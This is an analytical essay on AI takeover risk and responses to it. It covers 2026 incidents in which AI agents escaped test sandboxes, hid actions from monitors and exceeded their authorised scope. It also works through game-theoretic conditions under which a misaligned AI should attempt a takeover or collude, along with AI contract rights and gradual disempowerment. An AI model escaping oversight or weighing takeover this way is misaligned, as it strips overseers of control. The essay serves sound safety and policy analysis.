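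Cappelen and colleagues add the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, to the list of precedents. They also note that nobody has built an American nuclear power plant from scratch since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, though the accident injured no one. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and people have banned neither cars nor the machines that pollute. Death tolls alone don't determine how societies respond. A sudden, frightening event may provoke a stronger response than a much larger harm that people are used to.

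Proponents want a ban to last for thousands of years, and none of the precedents they cite has lasted nearly that long. A ban that held for fifty years would still be valuable, since researchers might use the time to learn how to build safe systems.

### Oversight that has to last

If people do build powerful misaligned systems, oversight has to keep working. Cappelen and colleagues think this would be difficult because the risk of failure has to stay extremely low, while the best safety tools depend on fallible steps. AI could help improve those tools, but the danger might grow faster than safety improves, and even a temporary gap could be enough for a disaster. Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that a world of perfectly safe systems would be a stable equilibrium.

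If oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, it has about a 96% chance of lasting from 2026 to 2070, but only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. For a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the annual risk would have to be about 1 in 9,500. These figures assume that the annual risk stays constant. If people got steadily better at oversight, most of the danger would be in the early decades, and the long-run odds would be much better.

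Cappelen and colleagues also use "survival" more broadly than Carlsmith would accept, counting humanity as having survived if AI systems hold political control but leave people free in their personal lives. Carlsmith's fifth premise could be true in that world, so oversight good enough for survival in this broader sense might still not prevent disempowerment.

### What companies did in 2026

In summer 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests, which gave society real incidents to respond to. In October, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called them "early warning shots" from systems that "aren't that powerful yet", according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026).

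OpenAI first responded by slowing its own work. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on rewards, for models it intended to release, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports. It used the pause to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report. This extra computing is an example of what Carlsmith calls an alignment tax, a burden that developers can avoid by being careless.

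Weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again for 11 days. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the company had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their isolated environments and reach the internet, but OpenAI says it found no route that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked.

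METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this.

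Anthropic said in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had also halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Holding back a finished product costs a company more than fixing a test environment, and it is good evidence that warnings can affect a company's decisions.

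Most of these measures made it harder for systems to escape or act unobserved. They probably reduce the danger, but they don't show that developers have corrected the systems' objectives, which is Carlsmith's first doubt. The incidents also continued. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October Anthropic's models tried to access government sites, and one sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia.

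### What governments did

On 29 September, technology leaders signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulatory. The next day, news emerged that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was investigating AI companies.

The FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, each was more than 50 pages long, and the agency also planned to question senior executives under oath. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had suggested that developers should be liable for any harm when tests in which they instruct agents lead to hacks. Eight states sued OpenAI at about the same time, but The News International describes that case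 as about young people's safety and mental health, so it isn't a response to agents escaping from tests.

President Trump continued to resist calls to slow AI development, which he considers vital to the national interest. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

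The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Those voters did not necessarily want controls on misaligned AI. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026) notes that local votes against data centres were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure.

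Legislators had plenty of proposals by then:

- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.
- **Anthropic's draft bill** would let the government ask a federal judge to halt a model that might soon cause a disaster, meaning over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
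- **The Sanders and Casar bills** would pause the development of systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process existed, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations.

All of these were still proposals at the end of November. The first would not cover the incident that inspired it, the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before representatives introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

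Congress and the states also disagreed about who should make the rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September draft of a Senate bill would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, originally barred states from adding certain new obligations. In November, one of its sponsors proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may act faster than Congress. A weak federal law that overrode strong state laws could therefore leave developers with less reason to be careful.

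### Which responses changed incentives

| Response | Who has to comply | Effect on incentives by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Only the company that chose to pause | Little effect on rivals, which could catch up in the meantime |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Only OpenAI | Rivals could still release similar models |
| White House accord | Signatories, voluntarily | Weak, since breaking it carries no legal penalty |
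| FTC investigation | Companies the agency investigates | Moderate, because careless testing could become expensive |
| Federal bills | Nobody yet | Potentially strong if Congress passes them |
| November elections | No AI company directly | Legislators have more to gain from regulating AI |

The FTC investigation was the clearest change for the companies. Even before a court case, a developer that expects to pay for its agents' break-ins has a reason to isolate its tests better. But an investigation of past incidents doesn't require every developer to meet a safety standard before training its next system.

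A few months is a short time to judge a society's response, especially since the damage was small. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) finds no sign in the companies' disclosures that any incident had caused more than $1 billion in damage, a thousandth of the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Judged by the three features that Cappelen and colleagues list, the incidents were clearly the work of AI systems, but they were small, and a configuration error or a badly isolated test looks easy to fix. Such accidents should therefore be expected to lead to repairs and investigations before they lead to a ban.

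## Rivalry, cooperation and power-sharing among AI systems and humans

A society that repairs its AI systems after each incident but doesn't ban them will end up with many AI systems, some of which will help people trying to stop misaligned ones. These defensive systems could make a large difference, because a misaligned system's success depends on the opposition it meets as well as its own ability.

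### AI systems as defenders

AI systems can help people defend against power-seeking AI without being fully aligned themselves. Carlsmith expects people to have help from AI that isn't agentic, from specialised or short-sighted agents, and from systems that behave well in at least some settings. A program that only flags suspicious network traffic doesn't make plans, and an agent with a narrow, short-term goal would gain little from a takeover.

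The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed Carlsmith's argument, thinks correction would usually be fairly easy. With many competing actors, a misaligned system would have to overcome many opponents at once. Cybersecurity would make it harder for the system to spread, control of computing power would limit how many copies it could run, and people would have other AI and new technology to help them. He makes exceptions for an explosive jump in capability, which could leave the defenders far behind, and for long-term deception by many systems together, in which case some of the defenders could themselves be misaligned.

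Ben Levinstein, a philosopher who also reviewed the argument, wanted more analysis of the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI. That balance depends on more than the number of systems on each side, since a thousand aligned customer-service agents would be little help against one misaligned system that runs a data centre. It also depends on what hardware and machinery each side controls, whether attack is easier than defence, and whether people can tell which systems are on their side.

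### Costs, shared flaws and collusion

Safe AI systems may cost more or be less capable than unsafe ones, a disadvantage known as the alignment tax. Carlsmith points out that it also affects people who use aligned AI to defend themselves. If a safe system costs twice as much to run as an equally capable unsafe one, the same budget can run only half as many defensive systems. A moderate tax might not matter much, since governments and companies can buy hardware openly, while a rogue system may have to steal hardware or hide what it has.

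Shared flaws are a more serious problem. Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of the world's AI, and each company's model has a 20% chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, there is only about a 6% chance that most of the world's AI will be misaligned. If all five companies rely on the same training method, so that their models are either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance rises to 20%, and in that case there are no aligned models left to resist.

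Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that copies of one model are best described as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. In that case, a million copies would give people a lot of labour but no independent check on the model.

Misaligned systems with different goals are rivals, but they may also share some interests. Suppose one system's goal is to make money and another's is to find prime numbers. Both fail if people shut them down, and each might do better with half the world's computing power than with none. But either could betray the other, and people could reward a system that reported a plot. The swarm that broke into Hugging Face is weak evidence about alliances between rival systems, because all its agents came from OpenAI.

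Misaligned systems might not need an agreement to end up seeking power at the same time. Carlsmith suggests that systems that had been waiting might start seeking power once other misaligned systems had disrupted society enough to make it worth the risk. People could then face many opponents at once, including systems they had been relying on for defence.

### When a takeover attempt is worth the risk

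A misaligned system that isn't certain to win has to weigh a takeover attempt against continuing to cooperate. Let W be the value to the system of winning, L the value of trying and losing, C the value of cooperating, and *p* the chance of success. An attempt is worth more than cooperation if:

*p*W + (1 − *p*)L > C

This is the same as:

*p* > (C − L) / (W − L)

If W is 100, L is 0 and C is 60, the system should try only if its chance of success is above 60%. The table starts from these values and changes one thing at a time.

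| Situation | W | L | C | Chance of success | Threshold | Worth trying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0 | 60 | 70% | 60% | Yes |
| Better terms for cooperating | 100 | 0 | 80 | 70% | 80% | No |
| Stronger defence | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40% | 60% | No |
| Milder punishment for failure | 100 | 30 | 60 | 70% | 43% | Yes |
| Deletion even for cooperating | 100 | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0% | Yes |

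Milder punishment for a failed attempt makes trying more attractive, and a system in that row should try even if its chance of success is only 45%. But leniency towards a system that admits to having the wrong goals makes trying less attractive, because it raises C. If people delete misaligned systems however they behave, such a system loses nothing by trying, so even a tiny chance of success is enough to justify an attempt.

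The threshold also depends on how much use a system has for extra power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's argument that extreme power generally doesn't serve a system's goals better than moderate power does. If he is right, C may be close to W. If a system gets 98 from cooperating, 100 from winning and nothing from losing, trying to win is better than cooperating only if its chance of success is above 98%.

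Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that extreme power probably would help a system achieve goals that have no limit in space or time. They also think that a sufficiently superior system could disempower humanity easily, and that doing so would therefore take few resources. The first point is a good reason to expect a large gap between W and C for some systems. The second, like Dung's argument from AI's future capabilities, assumes that the system would overcome its opponents.

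A real system might not make this calculation, and might instead act on learned habits that don't add up to a single consistent goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that such a system could still respond to incentives, particularly if training had selected its habits because they were useful. The threshold would then be a rough guide to when attempts become more likely.

War also destroys things that both sides want. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40% of the total to each. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. The same reasoning applies when AI is much stronger. If AI had a 90% chance of winning, fighting would be worth 72% to AI and 8% to humans, and a deal that left humans with 20% would still be better for both. Such a deal would avoid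 war but could leave people with very little influence over the future.

### Contract rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, want to make cooperation more valuable by giving AI systems some legal rights. Their proposal is meant for misaligned systems of very roughly human ability, because people can control much weaker systems anyway, and much stronger ones might have nothing to fear from people.

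Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property, so a company can delete or retrain a misaligned system at any time. This gives the system a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game. In each cell of the table, the first number is the value to AI and the second is the value to humans.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
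| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If humans leave AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is therefore better for AI whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threats of punishment don't help, because a misaligned system can already expect to be deleted.

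Salib and Goldstein think a simple right not to be deleted is too fragile a solution. In their model, the right could give AI a payoff of 1,500 for obeying people who exploit it, compared with 1,000 for fighting them, while humans would get 3,500. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would work. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving AI alone. People might also withdraw the right later, and a strategic AI would take that into account.

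They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. A system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it likes. Courts could enforce a small bargain like this, but they couldn't enforce a promise not to overthrow humanity, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful takeover. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a one-sided attack is worth to the attacker.

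### How long trade could keep the peace

That calculation leaves out discounting, or giving less weight to later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. This is true only if the discount per trade is very small. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades worth 3 each adds up to only 3,000, so an attack worth 5,000 is better however many trades follow. For trade to be the better choice, the discount has to be below 0.06% per trade, or about 20% a year with one trade a day.

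The numbers are only illustrative, but a limit like this exists whenever trades stay the same size. A risk that the arrangement will end has the same effect as a discount. A system that expected people to cancel its rights within a couple of years might therefore do better by attacking now.

Even if trade is worth more than an attack, both sides could end up fighting, because attacking is the better choice for each side if it expects the other to attack. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total to each side. Cooperating is then better only if the other side is more than 50% likely to cooperate. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough, but if it is worth 5,001, the chance has to be about 99.9%. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights would itself signal that humans intend to cooperate.

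Some evidence from human conflicts supports the view that trade discourages violence. One study found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded in the past. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But these cases may be a poor guide to conflicts involving AI systems, because neither side could copy itself or become several times as capable within a year.

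Trade also requires people to have something useful to offer. If AI could do every job better than people but was short of chips, it might still pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for more valuable work. People don't need AI chips to survive, but they do need energy, so if AI was short of energy instead, it would be competing with them for it. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument would fail in that case.

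They also recognise that property could help AI systems gain the means to disempower humanity. They would grant the rights only on the condition that systems do not use their wealth to become more dangerous, and would give them no right to copy or improve themselves. These limits seem sensible, but they would protect people only while people could still enforce them.

### Sharing power with systems that seized it

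Salib and Goldstein's proposal would give AI systems power by agreement. Carlsmith considers a worse starting point, where misaligned systems have already taken power and people either can't take it back or aren't willing to accept the harm of trying. A system might have spread too widely to remove, or it might control weapons that would make continued conflict extremely destructive. People might then share power with the system by reaching a compromise or confining it to a limited domain.

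Carlsmith thinks the situation would already be dire by then and doubts that it would be stable. Systems with sufficiently long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power, and they would keep getting opportunities as long as they remained in the world.

A deal could fail in this way even if everyone kept to its terms. Suppose a system's chance of winning equals its share of the world's resources, which starts at 10%, and it will attack once that chance passes 60%. If its resources grow by 20% a year and everyone else's grow by 3%, it will reach that point after just over 17 years.

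People could offer better terms as the system grew stronger. But if winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, a system with a 90% chance of winning will accept peace only if it is worth at least 90. People could therefore lose power through a series of concessions, without a war. If they expected this, they might attack while they still had a good chance of winning, and the system would have to take that into account.

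A deal could also encourage other misaligned systems to attempt a takeover. If a system that seizes some power but fails to take over can negotiate a comfortable settlement, L rises and the threshold for the next attempt falls.

Carlsmith doesn't analyse these scenarios in depth. Shared power might last longer under some conditions. A system with modest goals might have little use for more power. Other AI systems that benefited from the peace might help defend it, which could keep an aggressor's chance of success low even as the aggressor gained resources. But people could rely on those systems only while the systems had more to gain from peace than from helping to take what people owned.

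## Losing leverage through dependence on AI

A bargain with AI systems, like the bargains people already have with employers and governments, lasts only while people have something to offer. A company treats its staff well partly because they could leave. A government that ignores its citizens risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who disobey. People have leverage over an institution when it needs their labour, money or consent and so has to take their interests into account.

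*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove this leverage even if no system ever tries to seize power. People control institutions explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but they also influence them by being needed. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. Even very cruel regimes have needed people to grow food, fight and staff offices, which has limited how badly they could treat everyone and still survive.

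### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed around 60% of GDP for more than a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because they can do useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to more complex ones, but AI might take over those too.

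Competition would push companies to depend on AI. A firm that has a person check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Wage and safety laws also add to the cost of employing people, while AI comes with few equivalent costs. If students think AI will soon do a job that takes eight years to learn, fewer of them will train for it, which could leave fewer people able to do the work or check it.

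People could get richer while losing influence. Suppose the economy grows tenfold, but the share of spending that people control falls from 100% to 20%. They can buy twice as much as before, yet 80% of the economy now serves other purposes. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

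One objection is that AI systems have owners, who would receive the profits. That could produce extreme inequality, but humans would still decide what the economy was for. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for its owners to oversee. They also cite AI researcher Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its initial wealth. This is evidence that ownership doesn't guarantee power, though in that case the power passed to other people.

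### Culture

Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on the harm it could do. If AI systems produced, recommended and passed on most of what people read and watch, a harmful idea could keep spreading no matter how badly it affected people.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot encountered a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Their posts and the resulting news stories became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. But people did much of the spreading, so Sydney is weak evidence for a culture that no longer depends on them.

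People could lose control of the wider culture even if human culture didn't decline. Many Indigenous artists in North America use modern technology to produce remarkable work and share it widely, but their cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

### The state

Governments depend on citizens for taxes, and AI could reduce that dependence. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's earnings. A strike that halves those earnings costs it 40% of its revenue. If most of its revenue instead comes from taxes on AI companies and only 10% comes from taxes on earnings, the same strike costs it 5%.

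Political scientists study "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison isn't decisive, since Norway has large oil revenues and has remained a democracy. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, police and army, and AI might replace these workers too.

Dependence on AI may matter most in the army and police. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a government has to be careful about how it treats the communities they come from. Autonomous weapons have no ties to those communities, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it starts. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

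### Why one loss makes the others harder to correct

A healthy part of society may not reliably make up for a failing one. If people lost their jobs, for example, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could help people financially, but point out that citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The arrangement would protect people only as long as the government wanted to keep it.

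Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A state that regulates AI-made media to protect citizens from manipulation gains power over what they see. Giving voters more direct control over the state makes its decisions depend more on public opinion, which AI may be shaping. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation can spend money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and use the resulting laws and attitudes to automate further.

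These feedback loops make recovery harder but not impossible. How a country distributes its wealth matters, since governments can cut a monthly payment more easily than they can confiscate shares that citizens own. But property rights also depend on courts and police willing to enforce them. Limits on AI are also harder to maintain when they sacrifice more economic value, because companies and countries then gain more by evading them.

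### What this means for the disempowerment step

People could lose nearly all their influence over civilisation even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. One system might cut a company's costs, another draft a ministry's regulations, and a third help the police prevent unrest. People would lose influence because the institutions giving these instructions would no longer need them. Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover this outcome, even if the loss is permanent, because it involves no misaligned power-seeking. Any risk of it therefore has to be added to his 5.1% estimate.

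Dependence also affects the risk that his argument covers, because correction requires people who can recognise misaligned behaviour and institutions that can do without the system for a while. For example, a regulator might find signs that the AI running a country's payment system is diverting money. Switching it off would mean a difficult week if bank staff could still process payments without it, but if those staff had left ten years earlier, wages and food deliveries would stop. The regulator may also have only another AI system to check the evidence.

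Some invented numbers illustrate how dependence on AI affects the fifth premise. Suppose that, after high-impact power-seeking, people permanently lose power 30% of the time if their institutions can still run without AI and 70% of the time if they can't. If dependence is 50% likely, the overall probability of permanent loss is 50%. If dependence is 90% likely, the overall probability is 66%. Carlsmith's 40% probably already allows for some dependence, so this is a reason to raise his figure only if he underestimated how dependent institutions would become.

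A misaligned system would also need less capability to win against a society that depends heavily on AI. If the army already ran on AI that the system could compromise, the system wouldn't have to defeat human soldiers.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes both kinds of failure in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In the passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he expects machine learning to make us better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to "a slow-rolling catastrophe". He also warns that training can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence, and that these can come to dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns.

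The slow failure can make the sudden one more likely. Suppose a city judges its police by the number of reported crimes, and an AI system brings the number down by making crimes harder to report. Officials see good figures and gradually lose track of how much crime there really is. If the system has also learned to protect its own position, they will struggle to notice, because it produces the figures they would check.

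Christiano's greedy patterns clearly count towards Carlsmith's fifth premise if they involve a system that plans to gain influence because of a flaw in its objectives. If they are habits that spread through many systems only because companies keep copying whatever performs well, they are closer to the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Would people let it happen?

People might fight back long before they lost their leverage. Jedlička (2026) raises this objection to gradual scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?*, focusing on *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He says both include feedback that makes the problem worse but neglect feedback that would slow or reverse it, such as protest, political organisation and open conflict.

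Jedlička gives the examples of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. He notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. The American data-centre projects that companies cancelled in 2026 after local opposition are another small example of the feedback he has in mind.

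He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tighter control over companies. Societies might therefore adopt AI at different speeds, and some might stop or turn back.

Warnings about gradual disempowerment could help prevent it if enough people act on them. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a point at which people's expectations about AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, perhaps before the technology they fear exists. By October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* was introducing gradual disempowerment to a general audience.

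Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer. They argue that AI surveillance and automated security forces could make revolt ineffective. They also expect countries that give up the benefits of AI to fall behind, so the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence. Restraint in one region may therefore not protect the rest of the world.

Their answer is much stronger for the end of the process than for the beginning, when governments don't yet have automated police to suppress a general strike. While employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers, resistance can be disruptive enough to change policy. But people would have to recognise the danger during that period, and a gradual process that raises living standards may give them little reason to act until the period is over. Organised resistance could also fail, or frighten a government into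 automating its security forces sooner.

Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived, that suppressing a revolt can entrench the existing order, and that societies that have escaped past technological traps may not escape this one. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out. His critique is a good reason to consider a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't establish that people would win the conflict he expects.

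### Reliance on a personal assistant

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence about how AI affects people's control over their lives. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic when the paper came out, and the other two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

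Sharma and colleagues define someone as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, they counted conversations in which Claude confirmed a user's delusion, or in which a user repeatedly asked it for moral verdicts or for messages to send to a partner.

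| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | Below 1% |

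The rates are low, but in a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because a user who later regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

The trend comes from a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. A shift towards more personal topics can't fully explain the increase, since the rate also rose within those topics. People who leave ratings may differ from other users, and they may have become more willing to discuss their problems.

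Users also rated conversations that could disempower them more favourably than average, so a company that trained its assistant to maximise such ratings might encourage dependence. However, Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering responses.

None of this is strong evidence that civilisation is losing control to AI. The definition of situational empowerment sets aside a person's freedom and wealth, so even a prisoner can be situationally empowered. It doesn't measure leverage either. Someone who lets Claude write all their love letters can still go on strike, and workers can lose their jobs to an AI assistant even if they never use one. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and had one of the lowest rates, but programmers whose beliefs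 and values are intact may still be helping to automate the work that gives them leverage.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone, and that if the work they produce with AI poorly reflects their own values, a growing share of important work could diverge from what people want. Testing this would require evidence about what organisations produce and who makes their decisions, which private conversations don't provide.

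In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions they hand over to AI. He is particularly concerned about AI that selects the options people choose from, because nobody sees the options it leaves out.

Even these measures can be ambiguous. If officials override 20% of recommendations one year and 2% five years later, they may have stopped checking, or the recommendations may have improved. A more direct test of leverage would be to switch the AI off for a day and see whether the staff could still do the work.

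## Why partial, failed or reversible power-seeking may be likelier

If people can still do without AI for a while, a misaligned system may gain only a little power, or gain a lot and then lose it. Carlsmith's fifth premise would then be false, even if the damage exceeded $1 trillion and made his fourth premise true.

### Four outcomes short of disempowerment

Misaligned power-seeking can stop short of permanent disempowerment in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

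| Outcome | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | A system tries to get into outside servers and can't | Records of the attempt and of what stopped it, with no sign that the system kept any access |
| Harm limited to a place or sector | A system shuts down one country's ports for a month | Heavy losses there, while life elsewhere stays normal long afterwards |
| Power held for a time, then taken back | A system controls a region's electricity grid for a year | The owners give orders again, the equipment obeys, and the system can't get back in |
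| Lasting but contained presence | Copies survive for decades on hijacked devices | Over many years, neither the number of copies nor the resources they control grows |

One episode can include several of these outcomes. An AI system might shut down the ports, lose control of them after a month, and survive on a few thousand devices.

What people learn from a failed attempt depends on why it failed. If a security measure stopped the system, they learn that the measure works against systems of that ability, but if the system lost track of its plan, they learn nothing about the measure.

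The other outcomes take time to confirm. Harm that affects only one sector in its first week may still spread. A contained presence is even harder to confirm, because a system that can't grow may look exactly like one that is waiting for a better moment.

Terrible things can happen even if AI systems hold power only temporarily. Sienicki and Sienicki count even a civilisation-scale catastrophe as non-existential if people can recover from it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* grades loss of control from Level 0, where AI systems operate normally, to Level 5, where the mechanisms for controlling them have fundamentally broken down. We can't predict how an incident will end from the worst level it reaches, so it would also help to record how long people take to regain control.

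### Why total success is hard

The fifth premise is true only if misaligned systems win nearly everywhere. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has ten regions that defend themselves separately, and that a system has an 80% chance of overcoming each one. Its chance of overcoming all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. On average it would overcome eight, which would still do enormous harm.

The 11% holds only if the regions are independent. If all ten rely on the same few software suppliers, one weakness could give access to every region, and the chance of total success could be close to 80%. A system that had already taken several regions could also use their factories and computers against the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that, for safeguards in general, blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but we can't say much about the overall risk without also looking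 at alternative routes and at weaknesses that several safeguards share.

A system with a short-term or limited goal may also stop seeking power early. For example, it might steal computing power to finish a task by Friday, but a few servers could be enough.

Carlsmith finds it plausible that deployed systems will steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and that people will contain these failures even as they become more severe. His 40% estimate for the disempowerment step implies a 60% chance that power-seeking does not lead to permanent disempowerment even after it has done $1 trillion of damage.

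But he thinks people would have to contain the problem and also stop it from coming back. This would probably require changing at least one of its basic causes, such as the technical difficulty of alignment, the strong incentives to use risky systems, or the number of people in a position to take the risk. He would not be surprised if this proved difficult.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to expect limited outcomes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies. A notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) gives electricity as the comparison and quotes them as saying they don't mean to understate AI's impact. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", which they say is common in both utopian and dystopian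 forecasts.

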